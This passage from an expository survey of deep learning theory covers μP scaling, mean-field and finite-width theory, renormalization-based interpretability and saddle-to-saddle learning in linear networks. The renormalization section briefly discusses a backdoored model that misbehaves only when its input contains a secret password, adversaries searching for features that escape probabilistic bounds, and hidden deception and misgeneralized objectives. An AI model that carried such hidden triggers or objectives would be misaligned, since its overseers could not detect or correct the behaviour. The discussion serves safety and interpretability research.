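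The result is not true by definition, because Yang and Hu define kernel behaviour by how the output evolves, without mentioning features. It rules out, for example, a limit in which the output follows the NTK equation with a few higher-order terms added. They also prove that whenever features change in this sense, the similarities between them change too, so training cannot merely rotate the activations, a change that would not help a new final layer.

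The proof covers ordinary layered networks with one of two smooth nonlinearities, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with width. It considers only powers of n, so a fixed multiplier such as α = 30 leaves r at zero, and a network can formally belong to the feature-learning class and still be rather lazy. Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, extended the classification to adaptive optimizers such as Adam. The counterpart of the kernel regime for these optimizers is nonlinear, but pretraining still doesn't help in it. This is evidence against the idea that a better optimizer alone could make frozen features good enough.

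The default parametrization in common software is in the lazy regime. As the width n grows, its outputs diverge unless the learning rate shrinks as 1/n, and with that learning rate its infinite-width limit is a kernel method. Networks of ordinary width do learn features under the default settings, but they would gradually stop doing so as their width increased.

### The maximal-update rules

Yang and Hu's alternative is the maximal-update parametrization (μP), in which every layer changes as much as it can without blowing up. Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, put its rules in a practical form. Here n is the width and "fixed" means independent of n:

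| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer (and all biases) | fixed | ∝ n | fixed |
| Hidden layers | ∝ 1/n | fixed | ∝ 1/n |
| Output layer | ∝ 1/n² | ∝ 1/n | ∝ 1/n |

The default settings instead give the output weights a variance of 1/n and use one learning rate throughout. A linear network with one input, one output and n hidden units shows why that fails. Its output is f(x) = (v · u)x, where u holds the n input weights, each of order one, and v holds the n output weights. One step of gradient descent adds θu to v and θv to u, where θ depends on the error. The output then contains the term θ(u · u)x, which grows in proportion to the width because u · u is about n. Under μP, the learning rate for v is 1/n, so this term becomes about θx. The entries of v are of order 1/n, so u needs a learning rate of n for its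 entries to change by order one. This change contributes another term of about θx, and both layers learn at the same pace at any width.

The reasoning differs for Adam, whose steps are roughly the same size however small the gradient is. A hidden neuron sums n inputs, so if all n of its weights move in a coordinated way, each step must be proportional to 1/n to keep the change in the sum from growing with n. Transformers also need a change to their attention scores, which set how much one position in a text draws on another. Each score is an inner product of two d-dimensional vectors. It is usually divided by √d, which suits random vectors, but training makes the vectors correlated, so μP divides by d.

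### Following the features through training

Knowing that features change is less than knowing what they change into. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, calculate this with dynamical mean-field theory, a method that physicists first developed for spin glasses. They average over the random initial weights and find that a few kernels remain in each hidden layer. The feature kernel is

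Φ(x, t; x′, s) = φ(h(x, t)) · φ(h(x′, s)) / n,

where h(x, t) is the vector of inputs to the layer's nonlinearity for example x at time t. It measures how similar the layer's activations on x at one time are to its activations on x′ at another. A second kernel G does the same for the gradients that flow back through the layer. At infinite width both kernels self-average. Multiplying G for one layer by Φ for the layer below, and adding up over layers, gives the NTK at each moment and hence the evolution of the output.

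The difficulty is circular. The kernels are averages over neurons, but how a neuron behaves depends on the kernels. The usual solution is to guess and correct:

1. Choose trial values for all the kernels.
2. Use them to draw the random signals that a typical neuron would receive, and simulate many such neurons through training.
3. Average the products of their activations and of their gradients to obtain new kernels.
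4. Repeat until the kernels stop changing.

The simulation must also include memory. The same initial weights carry activations forward and gradients backward, so a neuron's past activity becomes part of its later input.

The computation this requires grows quickly. With P training examples and T time steps, each kernel is a table with (PT)² entries, and drawing random signals from it by standard methods takes on the order of (PT)³ operations. With a hundred examples and a hundred steps, each kernel in each layer has 100 million entries. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and 1,000 steps, it has 2.5 × 10¹⁵, and it would be far easier to train a wide network and measure its kernels. The theory is most informative when the data has enough structure to shrink these tables.

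### Infinite depth, transformers and mixtures of experts

Most large networks are residual, meaning each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing the total. With L layers, the additions must shrink as L grows to keep the total from growing without bound. If the layers' contributions are independent and random, their sum grows as √L, so a factor of 1/√L keeps it finite. In the limit, the total changes randomly from layer to layer, like the position of a diffusing particle. A factor of 1/L removes the random part and leaves the part that training has coordinated across layers, so the total changes smoothly with depth. According to Simon and colleagues, the two limits lead realistic transformers to qualitatively different solutions, and nobody yet knows which matters more.

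The order in which width and depth go to infinity may also matter, but *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) proves that it makes no difference for residual networks without nonlinearities. It also proves that the error from having a finite number of layers, L, falls as 1/√L. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many layers, so the infinite-depth limit may not be a very close approximation to a 100-layer network.

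Transformers can also grow in the number of attention heads, the size of each head and the context length, which is how much text the model can take in at once. In a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small networks, and a router sends every piece of text to only a few of them. Such a model can grow in the number of experts, the size of each, or the fraction in use. Adding experts of a fixed size does not make any one of them wide, so we can learn little about this kind of growth from a theory based on width alone. Simon and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 on limits for mixtures of experts, but they say that how all these limits interact still needs to be clarified.

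### Learning rates that carry over

These limits matter in practice only if real networks are close to them, and the best evidence that they are comes from tuning. If the curve of final loss against learning rate converges as networks get wider, its lowest point converges too, so a developer can find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one. *Tensor Programs V* argues that μP is the only parametrization that allows this transfer.

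Under the default parametrization, the best learning rate for networks trained on CIFAR-10 shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width rose from 256 to 8,192. Under μP, the best value at width 128 was also the best at 8,192. Yang and colleagues then tried it on large language models:

| Small model used for tuning | Large model | Cost of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 million weights | BERT-large, 350 million | about one pretraining run of BERT-large |
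| 40 million weights | GPT-3, 6.7 billion version | 7% of the cost of pretraining |

Both large models beat the published results for the same architecture, but the original developers may have tuned less carefully. The stable optimum across widths is therefore better evidence for the theory than the improvement over those results. Settings that prevent overfitting, such as penalties on large weights, do not transfer, and the method may not suffice for fine-tuning on small datasets. Experiments with transformers support transfer across depth, batch size and training time, but that paper gives no theoretical justification for it.

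Yang and Hu computed the infinite-width μP limit exactly for Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. The limit outperformed both the NTK and finite networks on word analogies, and the finite networks approached it as they widened. In the learned vectors, the names of American cities and states separated into two groups more clearly as width increased, while the NTK's vectors were essentially random. Yang and Hu found the same ordering of performance in recognising handwritten characters from a few examples.

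The theory describes the limit of infinite width, which doesn't by itself explain why transfer works so well at a width of a few hundred. Models in practice are far narrower than their datasets are large, so much depends on how quickly the best settings stabilise as width grows. Simon and colleagues point to three papers that take steps towards an answer (Noci and colleagues, 2024; Ghosh and colleagues, 2025; Hayou, 2025). These papers give evidence that under μP a small set of spectral statistics settles quickly with width and approximately governs the best settings. The curvature of the loss illustrates how such a statistic could matter. In a valley with loss ½λw², where λ is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with learning rate γ multiplies w by 1 − γλ, so w grows without bound if γ exceeds 2/λ. If a narrow network and a wide one have the same largest curvature, they also have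 the same upper limit on the learning rate, even if their other properties differ. Successful transfer therefore shows only that a few aggregate properties have converged, and the individual features might converge at much larger widths or not at all.

### The Discretization Hypothesis

Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and compare it to numerical simulation, as of weather, in which a computer replaces continuous space and time with a grid. A finer grid takes more computation and gives a smaller error. On this view, a finite width or depth typically makes a network perform worse, and its only benefit is to save data, time, memory and computation. Simon and colleagues concede that nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it.

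The Word2Vec results support this idea, as does the finding in *Tensor Programs V* that wider networks do better throughout training under μP. The proper comparison for a finite network is an infinite network that learns features, so finite networks that beat their infinite-width kernels, which are the lazy limit, are not counterexamples. *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) quantifies part of the idea by calculating the error from replacing each infinite layer with a finite sample of neurons. The error depends on how much the neurons vary and how sensitive the loss is to that layer. Theorists can also correct the limit with an expansion in powers of 1/width.

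According to Simon and colleagues, falsifying the hypothesis would require showing that finite size brings a general benefit that cannot be had in any other way. This would be hard to show. If narrow networks overfit less on some class of problems, a defender could reply that a penalty on large weights would do the same for an infinite network, and the critic would have to rule out every such substitute. Stating the hypothesis also requires care about which quantities go to infinity. An infinite network can fit a fixed dataset perfectly, and its loss no longer depends on model size, so a theory of scaling laws probably has to let data and width grow together.

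### Features without labels

For alignment, a theory of rich training could in principle fill a gap in the kernel account by predicting the size of each feature from the data and the initial weights. For instance, it might predict how strongly a network trained on CoinRun represents the coin's position. But someone has to know which feature to look for, because the theories' outputs don't identify the concepts that features represent. The mean-field equation returns a density over weight vectors, and dynamical mean-field theory returns tables of similarities between inputs. In the Word2Vec picture, the labels "city" and "state" came from people who already knew which names were cities and which were states.

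Even a complete table of similarities doesn't show how the network uses what it represents. Suppose Φ shows that a hidden layer groups CoinRun levels by the coin's position. The agent could be running to the coin, avoiding it, or using it as a landmark on the way to the wall. Reversing the sign of every output weight turns approach into avoidance without changing Φ for the last hidden layer. The mean-field density does include the output weights, so for a network with one hidden layer it shows which outputs each feature raises or lowers. But this describes only an effect on a single action. An objective shows up in how actions combine across many situations to bring about some outcome, and neither the density nor the kernels contain a variable for an outcome.

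## Finite-width corrections and renormalization

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin, 2021) calculates how far a real network departs from an infinitely wide one. It starts from the infinite-width network, whose features are fixed, and adds corrections in powers of the ratio of depth to width. It treats the passage from one layer to the next as a form of renormalization, in which physicists remove fine detail from a description step by step and track which quantities still matter at the coarser scale. Some alignment researchers hope to use renormalization to show which details inside a trained network they can safely ignore.

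### Signals in a random network

Take a network before training, with n neurons in every hidden layer. The preactivation z of a neuron is the weighted sum it receives, before the nonlinear function φ acts on it. Draw the weights at random with variance g/n and the constants with variance β. In a very wide layer, z is a sum of many small independent terms, so it has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and its variance q describes it completely for a given input. The variance in layer l determines the variance in the next:

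qₗ₊₁ = β + g E[φ(z)²],

where E averages over a Gaussian z with variance qₗ. The popular ReLU function sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so E[φ(z)²] = qₗ/2 and each layer multiplies the variance by g/2 when β is zero. With g = 1.8, the signal's variance falls to 0.5% of its original value after 50 layers. With g = 2.2, it grows 117-fold. Only g = 2 keeps it steady. The gradients that flow back through the network follow the same rule, so a poor choice of g also makes early layers learn far too slowly or too fast.

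The choice g = 2, β = 0 is the critical initialization for ReLU. For other activation functions, theorists also track the difference between two similar inputs. Each layer multiplies the square of this difference by about g E[φ′(z)²], where φ′ is the slope of φ. Physicists call the network ordered if this factor is below one, because different inputs become indistinguishable in late layers, and chaotic if it is above one, because nearly identical inputs end up unrelated. Critical initialization places the network on the boundary between these two phases. For the S-shaped function tanh, this requires g = 1 and β = 0, and the book identifies some functions for which no choice of g and β is critical.

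### What finite width adds

In a finite layer, the sum over neurons doesn't exactly equal its average. For a ReLU network with g = 2, each hidden layer multiplies the variance by

(2/n) Σⱼ φ(uⱼ)²,

where the uⱼ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance one. Each term 2φ(u)² has mean 1 and variance 5, so the whole factor has mean 1 and variance 5/n. The factors from L layers multiply, and the variance of the output signal therefore differs from one random network to another with a relative variance of

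(1 + 5/n)ᴸ − 1 ≈ 5L/n.

With 20 hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, the approximation gives 0.1 and the exact formula gives 0.105. The output variance therefore typically varies by about 32% between networks that differ only in their random weights, although a single layer contributes only about 7%.

| Hidden layers L | Width n | First correction, 5L/n | Exact relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
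| 20 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 130 |

The ratio of depth to width, L/n, matters more than the width alone. In the limit where depth and width grow together, the fluctuations persist, so the output variance is not self-averaging. The first correction is accurate when L/n is small but useless for a network with 100 layers of 100 neurons. The book calls L/n the cutoff of the theory because the ratio sets both the size of the corrections and the range in which the theory is valid.

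These fluctuations also make the distribution of outputs slightly non-Gaussian, with extreme values more common. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin track this with the fourth cumulant, which is zero for a Gaussian. For a deep network, they use one recursion for the variance and another for the fourth cumulant, dropping terms of order (L/n)² or smaller. Cumulants also help estimate how often a network gives rare outputs.

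The first correction lets the neural tangent kernel change during training. As summarised in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), the trained network behaves approximately like kernel regression with the average of the initial kernel and the network's own empirical kernel. We would expect an average if the gradients change steadily along the path from the initial to the final weights, since the midpoint then represents the whole path.

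Meta AI's *Advancing AI theory with a first principles understanding of deep neural networks* describes a network's ability to learn representations as proportional to its depth-to-width ratio, which is zero at infinite width. This is true only when the infinite-width limit is lazy, so it does not hold under the maximal-update rules. A model with 100 layers of width 10,000 has a ratio of 0.01, so its features would hardly change under the lazy scaling. The expansion therefore describes mildly rich training well, but theorists need a different starting point for networks whose features change completely.

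### Block averaging in a magnet

In a simple model of a magnet, each atom has a spin of +1 or −1, and neighbouring spins tend to align. To renormalize the model, a physicist groups the atoms into blocks, replaces each block with one number that summarises its spins, and rescales these numbers to make them comparable with the original spins. This gives a coarser model of the magnet with new interaction strengths, called couplings. The path the couplings follow as these steps are repeated is called the renormalization flow.

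The arithmetic is easiest for a hot magnet, whose spins are nearly independent. Each step adds up the spins in blocks of four and divides by two, which keeps the variance the same. If a weak magnetic field gives each spin an average of 0.01, the average for a block is 4 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.02, and it doubles again with every step. After five steps, each block covers 1,024 atoms and the average is 0.32. The fourth cumulant falls to a quarter at each step, so less than 0.1% of it remains after five.

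Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under coarse-graining, like the effect of the field, and irrelevant if it shrinks, like the fourth cumulant. A marginal quantity does neither, at least to a first approximation. Without a field, the hot magnet flows towards a Gaussian distribution, which is a fixed point because further coarse-graining leaves it unchanged. Near the critical temperature, where a magnet loses its magnetism, blocks of every size remain correlated and the flow approaches a different fixed point. A small departure from the critical temperature is relevant at that fixed point. Systems with different atoms can flow to the same fixed point and so behave alike at large scales, which is called universality. For example, the boiling of a liquid and the loss of magnetism share a fixed point.

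In a neural network, one layer can be treated as one renormalization step. A small departure from g = 2 compounds with depth, so g needs tuning just as temperature does. In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021), Roberts calls the infinite-width limit "generically an unstable fixed point", since at any finite width the non-Gaussian part grows with each layer, whereas block averaging shrinks it in the hot magnet. The comparison with physics is also looser than the shared vocabulary suggests. Unlike atoms, neurons in an ordinary layer have no positions, so a layer doesn't average over neighbours as a block does.

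### Layers, modes and fields

A restricted Boltzmann machine is a network that learns a probability distribution over visible units by connecting them to hidden ones. In 2014, Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab argued that the step from visible to hidden units matches a renormalization scheme by the physicist Leo Kadanoff. Stacking several machines would then correspond to repeated coarse-graining.

Training such a machine to reproduce the distribution of the data doesn't by itself make the hidden units keep large-scale features and discard small-scale ones. Greenspan and colleagues report later work suggesting that, without further assumptions, the machines do not always find the features that physicists look for in renormalization. Modern systems also rarely use these machines, because they proved hard to scale up.

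In 2018, Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel proposed a remedy that makes explicit what the coarse variables should preserve. For a small region of a physical system, their method finds a few variables that carry as much information as possible about distant parts of the system, so a detail is relevant if it helps to predict what happens far away. The method excludes a buffer zone around the region so that short-range correlations don't count. Researchers have since used improved versions on several physical systems.

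Jessica Howard and colleagues (2024) instead applied renormalization to the modes of a kernel in Gaussian-process regression, where an infinitely wide random network defines the prior over functions. With N examples and label noise of variance σ², a mode with an eigenvalue far below σ²/N is unlearnable because the data hardly constrain it. The method removes these modes, starting with those with the smallest eigenvalues, and adjusts σ² to compensate.

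The adjustment is needed because a large number of fine modes together act like noise. They vary so quickly that their combined values on two different inputs are almost unrelated, and the sum of their eigenvalues is added to σ². Suppose N = 1,000 and σ² = 0.01, so the threshold is 0.00001, and there are 100,000 modes with eigenvalue 0.000001. Removing them raises the effective noise from 0.01 to 0.11 and the threshold to 0.00011. A mode with eigenvalue 0.00005 was above the old threshold but is below the new one, and the share of it that the model is predicted to recover falls from 83% to 31%. According to Greenspan and colleagues, this approach can predict how the squared error falls with more data on many real datasets. That makes it one of the best-tested uses of renormalization in deep learning, though it predicts only an average error.

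Field theory provides a third approach, which Ringel and colleagues reviewed in 2025. A field theory of a network assigns a probability to every possible output function. For an infinitely wide random network, the logarithm of this probability contains only a quadratic term. At finite width n, it also contains higher-order terms, called interactions. If the weights are independent, a term of order r scales as 1/n^(r/2 − 1), so fourth-order terms shrink as 1/n and sixth-order terms as 1/n². Training makes the weights depend on one another, so this scaling no longer holds, and theorists have to solve for the kernel and the weights' statistics together.

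Researchers distinguish two ways the kernel can change during training: rescaling, which multiplies every similarity by the same number, and adaptation, which strengthens the directions that matter for the task. A 2025 theory by Noa Rubin and colleagues covers both. Kirsten Fischer and colleagues found in 2024 that networks can adapt most at the critical point between order and chaos, which connects the choice of initial weights to feature learning. Kevin Grosvenor and Ro Jefferson built a field theory from the network's internal equations, but it describes only the initial state, before training, and nobody yet knows how to extend it from simple networks to transformers.

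### From physics to a safety agenda

In March 2025 PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation, invited researchers to develop renormalization into a tool for interpreting neural networks. Lauren Greenspan wrote the roadmap for this "opportunity space", which she developed with Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira. They distinguish implicit renormalization, a theory of how a network organises information from fine to coarse, from explicit renormalization, a tool that researchers apply to a trained network to get a simpler description of it. An image generator that starts with noise is a good example of the implicit kind, since it settles the overall composition before the texture and its noise level provides a natural scale.

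PIBBSS set out four programmes. Researchers would first build small networks in which the correct coarse description is known, and develop tools that find features without human labels. Later they would try to derive safety guarantees and test the methods on large real systems. The tools would have to improve on sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several. For instance, a "scientist" feature may become separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Sparse autoencoders provide no principled way to choose the right level of detail.

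The 2026 paper by Greenspan and eleven co-authors turns this into an agenda called scale-aware interpretability. A renormalization scheme would take in a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, and one or more observables, meaning measurable behaviours that the coarse description must preserve to within a stated error. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance, and a bound on the effect of everything left out. The paper calls for a toy model of how features combine across scales and a general tool based on it, and leaves both to future work.

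The existing experiments are small, and most of them predate the agenda:

- David Berman and colleagues ranked a network's parameters by how precisely the data determine them, and used this ranking to prune a toy autoencoder.
- Another method encodes MNIST digits through correlations between pixels. A classifier could recognise the generated digits when the encoding went no further than correlations among three points.
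- *Renormalization Redux*, a blog post by Greenspan and a co-author, cites further MNIST experiments in which renormalization improved on the predictions of the infinite-width limit. The post also warns that the results are unlikely to carry over to models that require rich learning, because Gaussian methods happen to be enough for MNIST.

The blog post *Fruit of Preterition* proposes one way to carry out the agenda. It would build a random walk from a trained network's empirical kernel, so that the walker tends to step between strongly coupled inputs or parameters. Groups that the walker rarely leaves become the units of the coarse description. An eigenvalue λ of the walk corresponds to a timescale of −1/ln λ steps, so λ = 0.99 means about 100 steps and λ = 0.5 about 1.4. A wide gap between slow and fast timescales would indicate a natural cutoff. A network could fail this test by having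 no gap, which would give researchers reason not to trust any cutoff.

### From separated scales to a guarantee

The hoped-for guarantee rests on a separation of scales, which means that fine details can vary without materially changing coarse behaviour. An engineer can design a bridge without quantum mechanics because atoms are about a trillion times smaller than the bridge, and their individual motions average out. For a network, write c for the coarse features, f for the discarded details and X for the observable. The guarantee would be

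|X(c, f) − X(c, f′)| ≤ ε

for any two settings f and f′ of the details within some allowed range. If X were the probability that a model helps with a dangerous request, this would limit how much harmful behaviour could hide in the parts that researchers had not examined.

Showing that the details are small does not prove that they can be ignored. Suppose f never exceeds 0.01 in size. If X changes by at most one unit per unit of f, then ε is 0.02. If later layers amplify f a thousandfold, ε is 20. Many current methods rank features by how much they vary or by kernel eigenvalues, which leaves out this amplification.

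It is hard to bound how much a deep network amplifies a small change to its signal. At the critical initialization for ReLU, such a change keeps about the same length on average as it passes through a layer, but a large random weight matrix with g = 2 stretches some directions by a factor of about 2.8. Multiplying this worst case over 20 layers gives a bound of about a billion, although the typical factor is about one. The true worst case may be far smaller, but proving that requires knowing how the layers combine. Physicists can often rely on locality, because atoms mostly affect their neighbours and their influence weakens with distance. Greenspan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what the equivalent is in a network.

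They also distinguish a strict bound on all discarded components from a probabilistic one, under which the details have little influence given how coarse and fine features usually occur together. They consider the probabilistic version reasonably achievable and the strict one an ideal. The difference matters for safety because an attacker may search for exactly the unusual combination of features that a probabilistic bound allows. Researchers could still use a weaker bound to identify which parts of a network deserve attention, but it wouldn't justify the term "worst-case" in the paper's title.

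### Relevant to what?

Even a strict bound would cover only the chosen observable. In the magnet, flipping one of 1,024 atoms barely changes the average spin, but it always changes whether the number of upward spins is odd or even. Every atom therefore matters to this second observable, and block averages don't help. Much of a network's behaviour is probably less sensitive than this, but a model trained to misbehave only when its input contains a secret password could be almost as sensitive.

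The CoinRun agent has the same problem in a milder form. In the earlier example with 2% varied levels, the mode for the difference between the coin and end-of-level features made up only 1% of the kernel's total. Keeping only the other 99% would discard this mode. The remaining description gives the right action on 99% of training levels, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that pursues the coin from one that runs to the end of the level.

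A commenter on *Renormalization Redux* raised this as a general objection. Removing noise requires deciding what matters, and nothing inside the network determines that. The network's predictions of the next token, or piece of text, are the obvious candidate, but they include many unimportant details, such as a digression from which the model soon returns. People care about a model's effects in the world, which are much harder to define and measure.

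Greenspan and colleagues accept that relevance is relative, so they let researchers choose the observable, which may be a probe of safety-related behaviour rather than the loss. If the observable is whether the agent changes direction when the coin moves, the discarded mode in the example becomes the most relevant one. They also list "dangerously irrelevant" features as one way a scheme can fail. Physicists use this term for quantities that shrink under coarse-graining but still decisively affect large-scale behaviour, and Greenspan and colleagues treat the danger as a reason to choose observables carefully.

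This answer is consistent, but the person who chooses the observable must still do the hardest part. To ask about the coin, a researcher must already suspect that the agent confuses the coin with the end of the level. The scheme could then show which internal features control that behaviour and how much the rest can affect it, but it would not discover an objective that nobody had thought to test for. This matters less in physics, because universality means that many large-scale observables depend on the same few relevant quantities. If a network's behaviours had that property, a few well-chosen tests would cover many others. Greenspan and colleagues see no fundamental reason why they must have it. The 2025 roadmap adds that networks lack scales separated by many orders of magnitude, and that it is unclear whether a notion like deception would emerge as a natural feature at any scale.

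Another comment on *Renormalization Redux* asked how such methods could make sense of something as intricately organised as a tiger. In reply, a co-author suggested a more modest use. Physicists who study an impure metal keep the few nearest impurities in full detail and average over the distant ones. Researchers could similarly describe one behaviour of a network through a few specific circuits and treat all the others as a renormalized background. They would need other interpretability methods to find the circuits, and would use renormalization to estimate how much the rest of the network could disturb them.

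## Deep linear networks and the order in which concepts are learned

Explicit renormalization requires a trained network. For alignment, it would help to know before training which distinctions in the data a network will learn first, and whether it could learn these instead of the ones its developers wanted. Deep linear networks give the clearest predictions of this kind. They have several layers of weights with no nonlinear functions between them, so a single layer could represent any function they can. Their training is still nonlinear, because the output depends on products of weights from different layers.

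### The exact solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, a preprint that they published the following year, solved this training for a network with one hidden layer, whose output is W₂W₁x. Gradient descent on the squared error with very small steps changes the weights according to

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(M − W₂W₁C) and τ dW₂/dt = (M − W₂W₁C)W₁ᵀ,

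where τ is one over the learning rate and ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns. C and M are totals over the training examples. C contains the products of each input coordinate with every other, and M the products of the correct outputs with the inputs. The solution rests on three assumptions:

- The inputs are whitened, which means that their coordinates are uncorrelated and equally large, so C is the identity. M then contains everything about the data that affects training. A singular value decomposition splits M into modes, each linking one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs with a strength s.
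- The initial weights are aligned with these modes. Each mode passes through its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the others, so the modes don't affect one another.
- The initial weights are small and equally large in both layers.

Each mode then needs only two numbers, a for its weight into the hidden layer and b for its weight out of it:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab), τ db/dt = a(s − ab).

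The difference a² − b² never changes, so if both numbers start near zero they stay nearly equal. Setting a = b and writing u = ab for the size of the mode gives τ du/dt = 2u(s − u). Starting from u₀, its solution is

u(t) = s·E / (E − 1 + s/u₀), with E = exp(2st/τ).

The mode grows slowly while u is small, then quickly, and levels off at s. It reaches half its final size when E = s/u₀ − 1, which happens at

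t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/u₀ − 1).

With u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 is half learned at about 1.04τ and a mode of strength 1 at about 3.45τ. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has less than 1% of its final size. In a network with a single layer of weights that start at zero, each mode instead follows s(1 − exp(−t/τ)), so all modes are half learned at 0.69τ, whatever their strength.

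Random initial weights do not satisfy the alignment assumption, so the modes interfere with one another at first. In simulations with small random initial weights, Saxe and colleagues found that this interference delayed learning somewhat but that the formula remained a good approximation.

### From saddle to saddle

If all the weights were exactly zero, training would never begin, because the gradient for each layer is proportional to the weights in the other. This point is a saddle, where the loss is flat to first order but falls in some directions. The network is also at a saddle when it has fully learned some modes and none of the others. A linear network has no local minimum that is worse than the global one. From small initial weights, training passes close to a series of saddles, and the loss barely changes near each one and drops sharply in between.

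For the two modes above, the loss, defined as half the sum of (s − u)², starts at 8.5. It drops to about 0.5 once the network has learned the strong mode, stays there for a while, and then falls to zero. If the network learns many modes of decreasing strength one after another, the steps can blur into a smooth curve. Some theories of scaling laws use this idea.

The rank of the network's input-output map is the number of modes in it. Training raises this rank one step at a time by learning the strongest remaining mode, so theorists say it has a greedy low-rank bias. A network with too few hidden neurons for all the modes learns only the strongest ones.

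Simon and colleagues list several things that strengthen this bias: smaller initial weights, greater depth, more noise from small batches, and a penalty on large weights. The formula shows the first of these directly. With u₀ = 0.000001, the two modes reach half size at 1.90τ and 6.91τ, so the gap between them doubles, although each rise takes no longer than before. For D layers of weights that all start equal, the equation becomes

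τ du/dt = D·u^(2 − 2/D)·(s − u).

With three layers and u₀ = 0.001, the half-way times are about 2.4τ and 9.1τ.

### Animals and plants

The same three researchers later applied the solution to child development. Children tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and long periods of little change can end in an abrupt reorganisation. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, trained a linear network to predict an item's properties from its identity. This table slightly enlarges one of their examples:

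| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If each item has an input of its own, the inputs are already white and the table is M itself. It has four modes, shown here with the times at which they reach half size when u₀ = 0.001:

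| Mode | Canary, salmon, oak, rose | Strength | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | + + + + | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49τ |
| Animals against plants | + + − − | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15τ |
| Canary against salmon | + − 0 0 | 1 | 3.45τ |
| Oak against rose | 0 0 + − | 1 | 3.45τ |

The distinction between animals and plants is stronger than the one between canary and salmon because it involves all four items and more of the properties. Saxe and colleagues derived the same ordering for data from a simple imitation of evolution, in which properties pass down a branching tree and occasionally mutate.

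Learning in stages also produces temporary mistakes. The correct value of "flies" for the salmon is 0. Once learned, the two broad modes each contribute +0.25, and the mode that separates the canary from the salmon contributes −0.5. The network learns this last mode late, so its prediction that a salmon flies climbs to about 0.38 at 2.6τ before falling back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children who believe that worms have bones. A single-layer network that starts from zero never makes this mistake, because its modes grow in proportion to one another and their contributions always cancel.

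However, broad categories do not always come first, because the order of learning depends on the strengths of the modes, which depend on the data. People usually learn and use the word "bird" before "animal" or "robin". The theory can accommodate this if the middle-level categories differ from one another so strongly that their modes become the strongest.

A category can also be too weak for the network to learn at all. Suppose that K₁ of N₁ items share K₂ of N₂ properties, each with probability p, while properties otherwise occur at random with probability q. The network picks up the category only if

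[(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] · K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂)

exceeds 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26 and passes. One with 30 of each scores 0.71, and the network would miss it.

### Nonlinear networks

Saxe and colleagues first tested the formula on a nonlinear network in the original paper. They trained a tanh network to predict 1,000 properties of 32 items arranged in a tree, and its modes rose much as the formula predicted. They warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem. A tanh network with small weights is almost linear, so the formula should describe its early training well and become less accurate later.

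*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends parts of this picture by treating fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks together. In this paper, a solution is simple if a network can express it with few hidden units (neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads). The paper shows how training can move from simple solutions to more complex ones.

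In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) analysed how training leaves the first saddle, where all the weights are zero. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of the weight matrix in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, which is a factor of 2 in the sixteenth layer. They suggest that training then passes through a series of saddles of increasing rank, but their proof covers only the first escape. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has yet established this pattern for the whole of training, especially in deeper networks.

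Experiments do show networks learning simple functions first. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes 2019 work by Kalimeris and colleagues, in which a linear classifier could explain most of what a highly nonlinear network had learned early in training. This alone is weak support for the saddle theory, since other theories predict it too. A lazy network also learns smooth functions before fine detail. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) cites evidence that does not involve the course of training. Among randomly drawn networks that fit the training data, the most common functions are also the ones that gradient descent tends to find. The plateaus better distinguish the saddle theory from the lazy regime, where every error mode starts to shrink at once.

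### Concepts in image generators

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) tested the order of learning in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained small models on 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red objects, then asked for small blue ones. To produce these, a model must have learned to vary size and colour independently.

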